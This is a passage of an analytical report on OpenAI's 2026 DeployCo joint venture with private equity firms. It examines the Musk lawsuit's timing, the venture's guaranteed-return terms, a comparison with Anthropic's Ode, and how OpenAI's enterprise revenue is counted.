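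Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, donated to it, and started a competing AI company in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI's for-profit arm.

Musk argued that OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a nonprofit working for the good of humanity. His claims included breach of charitable trust (using money given for a charitable purpose in some other way) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence on OpenAI's promises unclear but let the case go to trial, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment. At trial, its lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions. Altman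 accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to help a rival business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put $134 billion at stake, more than the company had raised in its record funding round, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and end the company's for-profit status, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. In early April, he asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity. OpenAI complained that he was changing his demands just before trial and called it a "legal ambush", Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026) reported.

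Altman attended the opening arguments on 28 April and then left, according to a live blog by Robertson and Lopatto (2026). He testified on Tuesday 12 May, the day after DeployCo's launch, and told the jury that Musk had wanted complete control of OpenAI, as FOX 29's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI* reported. The lawyers made their closing arguments that Thursday.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers was free to disagree, but she accepted its verdict and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

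The decision depended on when Musk had learned of the alleged wrongs. Tom's Hardware explained that California allows three years to sue over a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Musk had filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates for those claims were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. He testified that he had delayed suing because Altman reassured him, and that he realised the truth only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had known of plans for a for-profit company since at least 2017 and had pushed for one himself.

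The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk called the judge a "terrible activist" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. According to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would struggle on appeal because whether the time limit had passed was a question of fact. The American Bazaar noted that the verdict removed the threat of a forced restructuring.

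The trial seems unlikely to have been the reason for DeployCo. DeployCo could not have paid for a defeat, since its $4 billion of outside investment was only about 3% of the $134 billion at stake and was meant for its own growth. OpenAI might have wanted to sign the investors before a bad verdict could scare them off, but they had just as good a reason to wait. They went ahead in the second week of the trial, so they either thought the risk was small or had terms that protected them.

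### Testing the explanation against the dates

Bloomberg reported on 16 March that OpenAI was in advanced talks with private equity firms. Anything that happened later cannot have started those talks.

| Possible cause | When it happened | Before 16 March? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's lawsuit | 2024 | Yes |
| Missed target for users | End of 2025 | Yes |
| Missed revenue target for 2025 | End of 2025 | Yes |
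| Missed monthly revenue targets | Early 2026 | Probably some of them |
| The Information's story about Friar | 5 April 2026 | No |
| The Journal's article and the share-price falls | 27 and 28 April 2026 | No |
| The trial | 28 April to 18 May 2026 | No |

The bad publicity therefore did not give OpenAI the idea for DeployCo, and it does not seem to have hurried the deal. By 22 April the investors already expected to close the funding in early May, and they closed it on 4 May. The publicity did not change the main terms either, since the valuation of about $10 billion and the investment of about $4 billion were the same in March as at the launch.

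The underlying problems are harder to rule out as a cause than the publicity about them. OpenAI's leaders knew by the start of January that ChatGPT had missed its user target, more than two months before the talks became public. They may have turned to businesses because of the miss, but they may already have been planning the venture, since talks that were "advanced" by mid-March must have begun some time earlier. The date of OpenAI's first approach to the investors and the board papers explaining the plan would help to settle this.

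Anthropic announced its own venture with private equity firms a week before DeployCo's launch. At the time, it was taking business customers from OpenAI and, according to The Next Web, had just overtaken OpenAI in annualised revenue. A company can evidently want such a venture when its sales are going well, so missed targets are not needed to explain why OpenAI wanted one.

Financial pressure could still have affected the kind of deal OpenAI made. Its venture raised far more than Anthropic's, and Axios reported that OpenAI had promised its investors a minimum return of 17.5%. A company in less of a hurry might not have offered that much.

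## The argument that OpenAI was buying a sales channel, and what it promised investors

OpenAI could have paid for DeployCo without private equity firms. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, February 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. At that valuation, OpenAI could have raised another $4 billion by selling about half a percent of the company.

The third explanation for the launch is that OpenAI wanted access to the investors' companies more than it wanted the investors' money. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* called the logic of the deal "distribution rather than capital". A software company usually sells to one business at a time, and each sale can take months. A private equity firm might own 50 businesses, so one relationship could lead to 50 introductions.

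Axios described private equity portfolios as a "built-in distribution channel", and OpenAI's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Capacity, a trade publication, argued that private equity firms matter because they control access to so many companies at once, not because they are especially sophisticated buyers of AI.

DeployCo's early plans fit the argument that OpenAI was buying a sales channel. Its clients would mainly be the investors' portfolio companies, according to the Financial Times article *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5bn to private-equity joint venture*. TPG (2026), the lead investor, said on an August earnings call that DeployCo had begun working with Conservice, a utility management company in TPG's portfolio.

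### How far an owner can steer a company's purchases

A private equity firm that owns most of a company can usually choose most of its directors. The directors hire and fire the chief executive and approve the budget, so managers have good reason to listen when the owner recommends a supplier. Reuters reporter Palyekar noted that private equity firms influence corporate spending on software and AI.

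Suppose a private equity firm owns a chain of veterinary clinics. The firm could introduce DeployCo to the chain's chief executive, write savings from AI into the annual plan, and tie part of the managers' bonuses to those savings. It would have a harder time making them choose DeployCo if a rival offered a better system for less.

The Next Web went too far in calling the portfolio a "captive channel". A portfolio company's directors generally have to act in its interests, and it may have other shareholders and lenders who would object to a bad contract. A firm that "sponsors" a business may own only a minority of it, and then can't force it to buy. The business may also have a long contract with another AI supplier.

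Private equity investors would also lose money if the companies they own overpaid DeployCo. If a firm owned 80% of a company and 5% of DeployCo, a $1 million overpayment by the company would cost the firm $800,000 and return at most $50,000 through its DeployCo stake. The firm would therefore want the company to buy only if the work was worth the price, so OpenAI can count on the investors more for introductions than for sales.

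Private contracts may give it more than that. The law firm Ropes & Gray represented Advent, Bain and Brookfield on separate "commercial agreements", using specialists in intellectual property, finance and employment. These agreements are not public, but they could cover discounts, ownership of new products, or a promise to bring in customers. OpenAI's announcement mentions no commitment by the investors to buy anything.

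By the summer, OpenAI's existing customers seemed to matter at least as much as the investors' companies. At the end of July, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers and planned to favour businesses that had long worked with OpenAI, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report.

An introduction also doesn't guarantee that the project will work. When the funding closed in May, The Next Web warned that private equity firms are generally better at restructuring a company's finances than at installing technology, and that large software projects in their portfolios have a mixed record. But TPG's chief executive, Jon Winkelried, said on the August call that AI projects need both engineers and people who know how to change a business, and that TPG has done this work for many years.

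### The terms of the deal

Reporters learned most of the terms from unnamed people, except for the size of the investment and OpenAI's majority control. The earliest detailed account of what OpenAI offered was Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026), published on 23 March, seven weeks before the launch. Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026) reported a further term, the cap on profits, in early May.

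| Term | Reported detail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $10 billion | Financial Times, Axios |
| Money from outside investors | About $4 billion | Financial Times, Axios |
| OpenAI's contribution | $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion | Financial Times |
| Control | Super-voting shares for OpenAI | Financial Times |
| Minimum return | 17.5% a year for five years | Financial Times |
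| Maximum return | A cap at an unknown level | Axios |
| Other protection | Priority over other partners and protection against losses | Reuters |
| Access | Early use of OpenAI's newest models | Reuters |

Super-voting shares carry more votes than ordinary ones, so OpenAI could keep control even if it later sold much of its stake. The Financial Times described OpenAI's $500 million as "its equity" and reported that DeployCo could buy technology with the OpenAI equity it held. This suggests that OpenAI contributed its own shares and may have put in little or no cash.

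In a fuller version of the Reuters story, Vinn and Hu reported that OpenAI was offering preferred equity, a stake in a company whose holders get paid before ordinary shareholders, often at a set rate. A return of 17.5% was much higher than usual for this kind of investment and, according to the Financial Times, roughly the least that a private equity fund might aim for. The investors were therefore getting a fairly normal private equity return with much less risk than normal.

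OpenAI did not mention the guarantee in its launch announcement, but Axios reported it the same day. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times' account, but the three outlets all report 17.5%. OpenAI was already offering the guarantee in March, before the stories about missed targets appeared.

The investors agreed to leave their money in for five years. A person familiar with the plans told the Financial Times that OpenAI would benefit from this "patient capital", and that the 17.5% was a floor the investors expected to beat easily. Vinn and Hu's source said DeployCo would earn money by charging for its engineers' work, taking a share of revenue from products it builds, and co-owning some of them. The source also said OpenAI expected DeployCo to become profitable.

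### What the guarantee could cost

A 17.5% return on $4 billion is $700 million a year, or $3.5 billion in returns over five years if it does not compound. If it does compound, the stake must grow to $4 billion × 1.175⁵, or about $8.96 billion, over the same period.

Nobody has said publicly whether the return compounds. Axios reported in early May that investors could leave after five years "with a 17.5% gain", which could even mean a single payment of 17.5%.

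| Meaning of "17.5%" | Investors' gain | Value after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Once, for the whole period | $0.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Every year, without compounding | $3.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Every year, with compounding | $4.96 billion | $8.96 billion |

The first meaning is unlikely because it would give investors only about 3.3% a year, which is not significantly higher than usual, and because the Financial Times reported an annual return.

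The public reports also don't specify who would pay if DeployCo fell short of the guaranteed return. The Next Web took the guarantee to mean that OpenAI would make up the difference, which it could do in two ways. Suppose the return compounds and DeployCo is worth $14 billion after five years, the same as just after the investment. An ordinary stake of 4/14, or about 29%, would be worth $4 billion, $4.96 billion less than the investors were promised.

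OpenAI might have to pay the investors that $4.96 billion in cash, which it needs for computing. Or the investors might use their priority over the other owners to take $8.96 billion of DeployCo's value, leaving OpenAI and any other owners with about $5 billion instead of $10 billion. OpenAI would lose roughly the same amount either way, but in the second case it would have to find cash only if DeployCo was worth less than $8.96 billion.

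The Next Web put OpenAI's exposure at up to $700 million a year. But if DeployCo became worthless and the guarantee covered the original investment as well as the return, OpenAI could owe the full $8.96 billion.

The cap would limit investors' returns if DeployCo did very well. Suppose, for example, that investors could take out no more than three times their money, or $12 billion. If DeployCo was worth $56 billion after five years, an ordinary 4/14 stake would be worth $16 billion, so the cap would leave $4 billion of that to OpenAI and any other owners. A cap would therefore partly address The Next Web's concern that the investors would take too much of the gains if DeployCo was spectacularly successful.

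With a minimum and a maximum return, the investment looks a lot like a loan, and The Next Web compared it to one from a credit fund. It also warned that accountants and regulators might treat the investment as debt. Mergers & Acquisitions' *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially to list its shares. A public version of that filing could settle some questions about the guarantee.

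The guarantee also weakens the sales-channel explanation, because it would give investors less financial reason than ordinary shareholders to bring DeployCo customers. If the return compounds, an ordinary 4/14 stake would not be worth more than the promised $8.96 billion until DeployCo was worth about $31 billion. Investors would therefore receive the same amount whether DeployCo was worth $15 billion or $30 billion, though they could still gain if its work made their own companies more profitable.

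### Anthropic's venture

Anthropic's rival venture launched in July as Ode, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *Anthropic, Blackstone and H&F Launch Ode, AI Services Company Backed by Consortium* (2026). Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) lists General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Apollo, GIC and Sequoia Capital as backers alongside Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs.

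The venture's engineers work much as DeployCo's do, but with Anthropic's Claude models. Quartz (2026) reported that the venture's first customers would include its backers' portfolio companies and independent businesses. Anthropic cited community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as examples of businesses that could benefit but lack the staff to do the work themselves.

The financial terms are very different.

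| | DeployCo | Anthropic's venture |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed | About $4 billion from outside investors | About $1.5 billion in total |
| AI company's contribution | $500 million at first | About $300 million |
| AI company's ownership | Majority | Minority |
| Guaranteed return | 17.5% a year | None |

Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman also put in about $300 million each, and Goldman Sachs about $150 million, according to CRN. Axios reported that the $1.5 billion was effectively the venture's valuation too. At that valuation, Anthropic and Blackstone would each get about 20% for their $300 million.

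OpenAI's investors got a much smaller share for their money. If DeployCo had divided its ownership in the same way, $4 billion from investors and $500 million from OpenAI would have given the investors about 89%. At a $10 billion pre-money valuation, they got about 29%. Most of the $10 billion had to reflect OpenAI's other contributions, such as its technology, name and staff, because DeployCo was only beginning to hire.

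OpenAI may have offered the guarantee to get investors to agree to that arrangement. Paying $4 billion for a minority stake in a new company that someone else controls is a big risk, and a promised return makes the high valuation easier to accept. Anthropic gave its partners a larger share and more equal standing, so it may not have needed to guarantee them a return.

Axios reported that shareholders in OpenAI's venture could not invest in Anthropic's, and vice versa, though Goldman Sachs apparently got an exception because both companies wanted its help with their stock market listings. OpenAI would have had less reason for such a rule if it had only wanted money. However, the rule does not stop the investors' companies from buying Claude, and TPG owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

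Ode plans to sell far outside private equity, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Parekh summarised in August. For Anthropic, at least, the investors' companies seem to be a starting point rather than the whole market. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that private equity firms and AI companies were still working out how to charge customers and how to hire enough engineers.

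### Was the guarantee a sign of need?

The Next Web saw the guarantee as a sign of how urgently OpenAI wanted business customers, since it was a large promise from a company still losing money. Competition from Anthropic also gave OpenAI good reason to hurry. The two companies were competing for private equity partners in March, and Reuters described OpenAI's offer as the sweeter one. By 22 April, Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than trebled during the year, according to the Financial Times.

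The argument that OpenAI needed the investors' cash is much weaker. The $4 billion would cover only about five weeks of OpenAI's adjusted operating losses at the third-quarter 2026 rate. The money also belongs to DeployCo, so OpenAI cannot simply use it to pay for data centres. OpenAI also continued to find investors elsewhere, and by early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

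Reuters' sources gave a narrower financial motive. They said a joint venture could absorb the high initial cost of sending engineers to customers, and would give investors a clearer view of how that business was doing before a stock market listing. Moving the cost to a joint venture would probably help OpenAI's cash more than its reported losses, because a company that controls another normally has to include all of that company's costs in its own accounts, even if outsiders own part of it.

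If OpenAI was paying for distribution, it may have paid a lot. The promised $700 million a year works out to $350,000 for each of 2,000 businesses, or $3.5 million per customer if only one in ten became a customer. OpenAI might not have to pay this itself, because DeployCo could earn the investors' return. But to justify the promise on its own, the channel would have to produce roughly that much profit per customer each year.

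The terms are more consistent with a company that wanted to gain customers quickly and keep control than with one that was short of money. Anthropic reached a similar group of companies without a guarantee, so access alone does not explain why OpenAI offered one. OpenAI's majority stake and the high valuation probably explain more of the difference.

### Why some private equity firms declined

At least two private equity firms turned down both ventures, according to Reuters. They had doubts about the economics, how flexible the partnerships would be, and how much profit they would make.

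Thoma Bravo, one of the largest investors in software companies, decided not to take part after discussions led by its managing partner, Orlando Bravo. A person familiar with the decision told Reuters that Bravo questioned the ventures' long-term profits and said many of the firm's companies were already using AI tools.

Some other investors told Reuters that large private equity firms could already deal directly with OpenAI and Anthropic without investing. They doubted that a joint venture would give their companies much better access or bring in more revenue. Any large benefit would probably depend on board seats, bigger stakes or other terms that only the lead partners could get. Early access to new models would be useful, but perhaps only for the few weeks or months before everyone else could use them.

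These investors also thought that some firms were joining because their own backers wanted to see an AI plan. Private equity firms had put hundreds of billions of dollars into software companies, and Axios reported that AI was badly hurting the value of those investments. Axios described the ventures as partly defensive because they would give firms closer access to AI expertise they knew they lacked.

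TPG expects to use that expertise when buying companies as well as when running them. Its president, Todd Sisitsky, said on the August call that working with AI companies helped TPG judge how AI would affect businesses it might buy. If DeployCo helped TPG avoid one bad billion-dollar purchase, that could be worth more than several years of returns on TPG's stake.

### Why consultancies invested in a possible competitor

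McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini invested in DeployCo even though it does some of the same work they do. Axios's generous explanation was that the firms would learn more about OpenAI's technology and plans, which they could pass on to clients. Its more cynical explanation was that OpenAI had persuaded them to help fund a business that would replace them.

Both could be true. If OpenAI was going to build a consulting business anyway, refusing to invest would not have stopped it. A consultancy with a stake would get something back if DeployCo took some of its work, and might hear earlier about products its clients would ask for. The amounts the three invested are not public, nor is whether they have the same guarantee as the private equity firms.

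OpenAI also has reasons to want consultancies involved. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said AI companies lack consultancies' access to boards and senior executives, according to 赵's summary of the Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI disputed this, saying it often discusses AI strategy with company boards, but it had put $150 million into a new partner network with consultancies including Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture. Vikas Taneja, who runs partnerships at Boston Consulting Group, said consultants' main advantage was helping organisations through wider changes.

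A bank that wants AI to assess loans, for example, may need engineers to build the system and consultants to reorganise the department that uses it. DeployCo and a consultancy could work together on that project. They would compete if DeployCo also offered to reorganise the department, or if the consultancy trained enough engineers to build the system itself.

Anthropic tried to avoid this conflict by dividing the market by company size. It said that firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC lead its work with the world's largest companies, while the new venture would serve mid-sized ones. Fortune (2026) still described the venture as a direct competitor to the big consultancies. OpenAI has announced no such division, and TPG says DeployCo was built to help large enterprises, which are the most important clients for McKinsey and Capgemini.

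## How much OpenAI earns from businesses and how the figure is counted

OpenAI launched DeployCo at least partly to sell more to businesses, and those sales grew quickly in the months that followed. It is harder to tell how quickly, because OpenAI's executives have described them as a share of revenue without giving an amount.

### The share from January to November

In April, when enterprise revenue was "more than 40%" of OpenAI's total, Dresser expected it to match consumer revenue by the end of 2026. It did so about five months early. Friar told shareholders in August that businesses now brought in more revenue than consumers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*, which cited a person at the meeting. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), citing an article in TIME, dated the change to July. On 4 November, Brockman told a Wall Street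 Journal conference in California that most of OpenAI's revenue came from business customers, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

Friar also told the shareholders that "we entered the year at 60-40", so businesses supplied about 40% of revenue in January, and that share had hardly moved by the time Dresser wrote in April. Sales to businesses had been growing only slightly faster than the rest of the company's revenue, though Dresser offered the figure as a sign of how eager business customers had become.

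Most of the change came between April and July. Friar said that July's revenue was 20% higher than June's and that business customers were up 32%, which could refer to their number or their spending. If their spending rose 32%, they must have provided at least 45% of June's revenue to provide more than half of July's.

DeployCo can't have caused this large increase in OpenAI's sales to businesses, since it was still choosing its first customers at the end of July. The increase supports OpenAI's claim that businesses wanted its technology, but it also suggests that many of them could start using it without DeployCo's engineers.

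### What the share is worth

OpenAI has rarely given its total revenue and the share from businesses for the same date, so converting that share into dollars usually requires estimating the total. First-quarter revenue works out to about $23 billion a year, while The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* put the run rate at roughly $30 billion when it reported that quarter's results. A run rate of $25 billion is a reasonable estimate for April.

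| Date of the share | Share from businesses | Nearest run rate | Businesses, annualised | Everything else, annualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40% | Just over $20 billion | About $8 billion | About $12 billion |
| April | Just over 40% | About $25 billion | About $10 billion | About $15 billion |
| August | Just over half | $40 billion | About $20 billion | About $20 billion |
| November | More than half | About $50 billion | More than $25 billion | Less than $25 billion |

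The last two columns are estimates. For instance, Brockman spoke in November, but the $50 billion run rate is for the end of September. If business sales kept growing in October, the figure for November would be higher.

Even so, the table shows that revenue from businesses at least doubled between April and the autumn. Consumer revenue almost certainly grew too. At a run rate of $50 billion, businesses would have to supply 70% of revenue for the rest to be only $15 billion, as it was in April. If they supplied 60%, the rest would be $20 billion, a third more than in April. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's consumer business added more revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. Businesses became the larger group because their spending grew faster, so their rising share does not mean consumers were leaving.

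### Revenue by quarter

OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Information, which cited documents OpenAI had shared with shareholders. Reuters could not immediately verify the figure (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*). Revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Dina.

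OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter to $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. The company told investors the result on a call on 10 November, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment publicly.

The second quarter was slow only by the standards of the AI industry. Growth of 18% every quarter would nearly double a company's revenue in a year, while growth of 50% every quarter would multiply it by about five.

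OpenAI launched DeployCo in the middle of that slower quarter, which fits the argument that financial worries contributed to the launch. Those worries had eased by the autumn, at least about sales. OpenAI could now reach its $30 billion goal for the year even if its revenue fell by almost 25% in the last three months of the year.

### Why sales picked up

In *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, 吕 (2026) reported for the Chinese business news service Yicai that Brockman called the first half of the year tough. OpenAI had trailed Anthropic in selling to companies, and Codex had attracted limited attention. 吕 linked the faster growth in the third quarter to new products, including ChatGPT Work and the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

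Altman told TIME, "We clearly had some missteps as a company," and admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind in its products and part of its research. OpenAI responded by dropping side projects, including the Sora video app and its Atlas web browser, according to eWeek. It merged the teams and computing power behind Codex and ChatGPT, and gave ChatGPT Work some of Codex's abilities as an agent. Office workers who don't use coding tools could then hand over whole tasks much as programmers did.

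The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also credited OpenAI's recent models and business products. Bloomberg also cited new models and agents, but added aggressive price cuts as a cause.

A price cut raises revenue only if increased usage more than makes up for it. If OpenAI had cut all its prices by 30%, for example, customers would have had to use 43% more to keep revenue level. For revenue to grow as much as it did in the third quarter, they would have had to use more than twice as much.

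More efficient models can reduce what customers pay OpenAI for the same work, even without a price cut. Friar told shareholders that OpenAI's newest model was 54% more efficient at agentic coding tasks. If that means it needs 54% fewer tokens for the same task, a job that used to cost a customer $1 would cost 46 cents at the same price per token. The customer would have to run more than twice as many jobs for OpenAI to earn the same amount.

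Friar said customers had moved on from "tokenmaxxing" and now looked at what they got for their money. The Next Web described tokenmaxxing as letting staff run up open-ended AI bills for little return. Shareholders also asked about Chinese open-source models, which companies can run themselves. Brockman replied that people were wrong to think open source was cheaper.

Advertising contributed little to the $3.3 billion growth in OpenAI's quarterly revenue. In August, ad revenue was running at close to $1 billion a year, or about $250 million a quarter.

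The other causes overlapped, so it isn't possible to say how much each one mattered. A company that moved its coding work to OpenAI in August may have done so for the better model, the lower price or both. Customers who came for the model may stay as long as it remains the best, but those who came for the price may leave when a rival cuts its prices.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

On 29 September, Mills reported in Axios that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Less than two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that documents OpenAI had shared with its backers gave a figure close to $50 billion for the end of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

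Calling the first figure "recurring" made it sound more dependable than it was. Recurring revenue usually means income from subscriptions and contracts that continue until the customer cancels. OpenAI also charges by use and sells advertising, and what those customers spend in September does not commit them to spending as much in October.

The quarterly results show that $70 billion can't be a run rate in the ordinary sense. It would require $5.8 billion of revenue in September, more than half of the quarter's total, which would leave about $2.1 billion a month for July and August. OpenAI's revenue would have had to fall from its spring average of $2.2 billion a month and then almost treble in September, but Friar had said that sales rose 20% in July.

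The lower figure avoids this problem because it leaves an average of $2.9 billion each for July and August. The $40 billion run rate that Friar gave in August also fits, because $10 billion of revenue in a quarter is equivalent to $40 billion a year.

The gap came from how sales through partners are counted. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power and software over the internet. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and OpenAI would report $80, although both would have $80 left after the provider's cut.

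Accountants call the first method gross and the second net. The choice depends on whether the AI company is the principal in the sale, meaning that it controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, or an agent that helps someone else make the sale. A shop that buys shoes and resells them is a principal, while an auction house that takes a commission is an agent. Two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

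Mills's sources said OpenAI had "grossed up" its figure to $70 billion because investors wanted to compare it with Anthropic's. A person familiar with the matter gave CNBC a similar explanation for the network's own figure of $68 billion, but mentioned partnerships with companies like the chipmaker Nvidia. It is unclear which of OpenAI's sales with Nvidia that would cover.

If partner sales explain the whole gap, OpenAI's partners were keeping about $20 billion a year out of $70 billion, or 29%. If OpenAI receives $70 of every $100 that its partners charge, they would have to sell $67 billion a year of its services to account for the gap. That would leave almost none of the $70 billion for ChatGPT subscriptions and everything else that OpenAI sells directly. If it receives only $20 of every $100, they would need to sell $25 billion. OpenAI therefore probably gets a small part of what customers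 pay its partners, or some of the $20 billion has another explanation.

In September, Mills reported that OpenAI's run rate had risen by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. That growth figure is better supported than the total. Second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $27 billion a year, and $50 billion is 87% more than that.

Mills also reported that revenue from businesses had more than doubled over the same period. If businesses supplied half of revenue at the start, and their spending doubled while the total rose 70%, they would have supplied 59% by the end, and consumer revenue would have grown by 40%. But companies probably make most of the purchases that go through cloud partners, so counting those sales in full would produce a larger business share than OpenAI's usual method does.

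Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, wrote that people took the $20 billion difference as an admission that AI companies' businesses were weaker than their leaders had suggested. That goes too far, since OpenAI had not lost $20 billion of sales. The complaint about how the number reached the public is fairer, because the first reports did not explain the method and OpenAI was negotiating a new funding round at the time. OpenAI was later reported to be seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is 25 times annualised revenue of $50 billion but only about 18 times $70 billion. Investors who took the higher revenue figure for OpenAI's normal measure would have thought the shares much cheaper than they were. Some investors must have known how OpenAI calculated the figure, if Mills's sources are right that investors had asked for the comparison.

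### How OpenAI compares with Anthropic

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which covers the company's filing with the US securities regulator. The filing also gives revenue for the second quarter and for the first half of the year, so first-quarter revenue can be calculated by subtraction.

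| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Growth on the quarter before | Anthropic | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | Not reported | $4.7 billion | Not reported |
| Second | $6.7 billion | 18% | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third | $10 billion | Nearly 50% | $17.0 billion | 47% |

OpenAI was $1 billion ahead of Anthropic in the first quarter and $4.9 billion behind in the second. In the third quarter the two grew at almost the same rate, and because Anthropic was larger, its lead widened to about $7 billion. Many reports on that quarter described OpenAI as speeding up and Anthropic as slowing down, which is true of their growth rates.

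Part of that lead comes from the different treatment of partner sales. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that the net method would reduce its revenue by only 6% to 10%. That reduction would put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $15.3 billion to $15.9 billion, still more than 50% above OpenAI's.

Counting OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own narrows the gap further. If partner sales raised revenue for the whole quarter by the same proportion as they raised the September run rate, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $14 billion instead of $10 billion, and Anthropic would have been ahead by about $3 billion. This estimate is rough because partner sales may have been unusually high in September, but Anthropic appears to have earned more by either method.

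Anthropic's filing also shows how much price cuts can reduce revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that lower prices on new models and discounts in contracts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. It would have risen by about $6 billion without those reductions if usage had been the same, but the lower prices probably brought in some of that usage. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for its own price cuts.

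### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not publicly defined enterprise revenue. Friar referred to "enterprise", Brockman to business customers, and Mills's sources to business-to-business revenue, and these may not all cover the same sales. Dresser mentioned API use and Codex in the same paragraph as the 40% figure, and listed Cursor, which makes a coding tool, among the customers. OpenAI therefore probably counts API sales as enterprise revenue, even if the end user is a consumer.

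Other sales are harder to classify as business or consumer. A freelance designer might pay $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus and use it only for clients' work. Advertisers are businesses, but their ads appear in a consumer product. Friar put advertising at $2 billion a year before the holiday season, which is 4% of a $50 billion run rate. If businesses supplied 52% of revenue with advertising counted as business revenue, their share would fall to 48% if it were counted as consumer revenue. If Brockman's majority is narrow, it could depend on how such sales are classified.

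Average spending per customer is also a poor guide to where the revenue comes from. Friar counted 2.5 million business customers in September, so $25 billion a year would average $10,000 each, roughly what a firm with 40 standard ChatGPT seats pays. But a few hundred very large companies could account for much of the total, and OpenAI has not said how many customers spend $1 million or more.

Anthropic had to disclose more because it was selling shares to the public. At the end of September it had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to Rijo. More than 1,900 had brought in over $1 million and about 250 over $10 million, so the last group accounted for roughly $2.5 billion or more.

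Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure usually compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year ago, counting customers who left as spending nothing. At 900%, customers who together spent $1 million a year ago would now spend $9 million. OpenAI has not published its own figure or said how many of its business customers renew.

Even when retention is high, customers may be free to leave. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must keep paying for its computing power. OpenAI has not disclosed how long its own business contracts last or how much they require customers to spend. An insurer that paid for each use of the API could cut its spending next month, whereas a three-year contract with a minimum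 payment would give OpenAI income it could plan around.

OpenAI's business revenue has clearly grown, but a few good months can't show whether it will provide the steadier income that OpenAI is said to have sought from businesses. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, so the public may have to wait until then to see contract lengths and renewal rates.

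## Whether sales growth can cover OpenAI's losses and computing bills

OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, but its losses widened. How serious this is depends largely on how long OpenAI can fund the losses.

### Losses and margins

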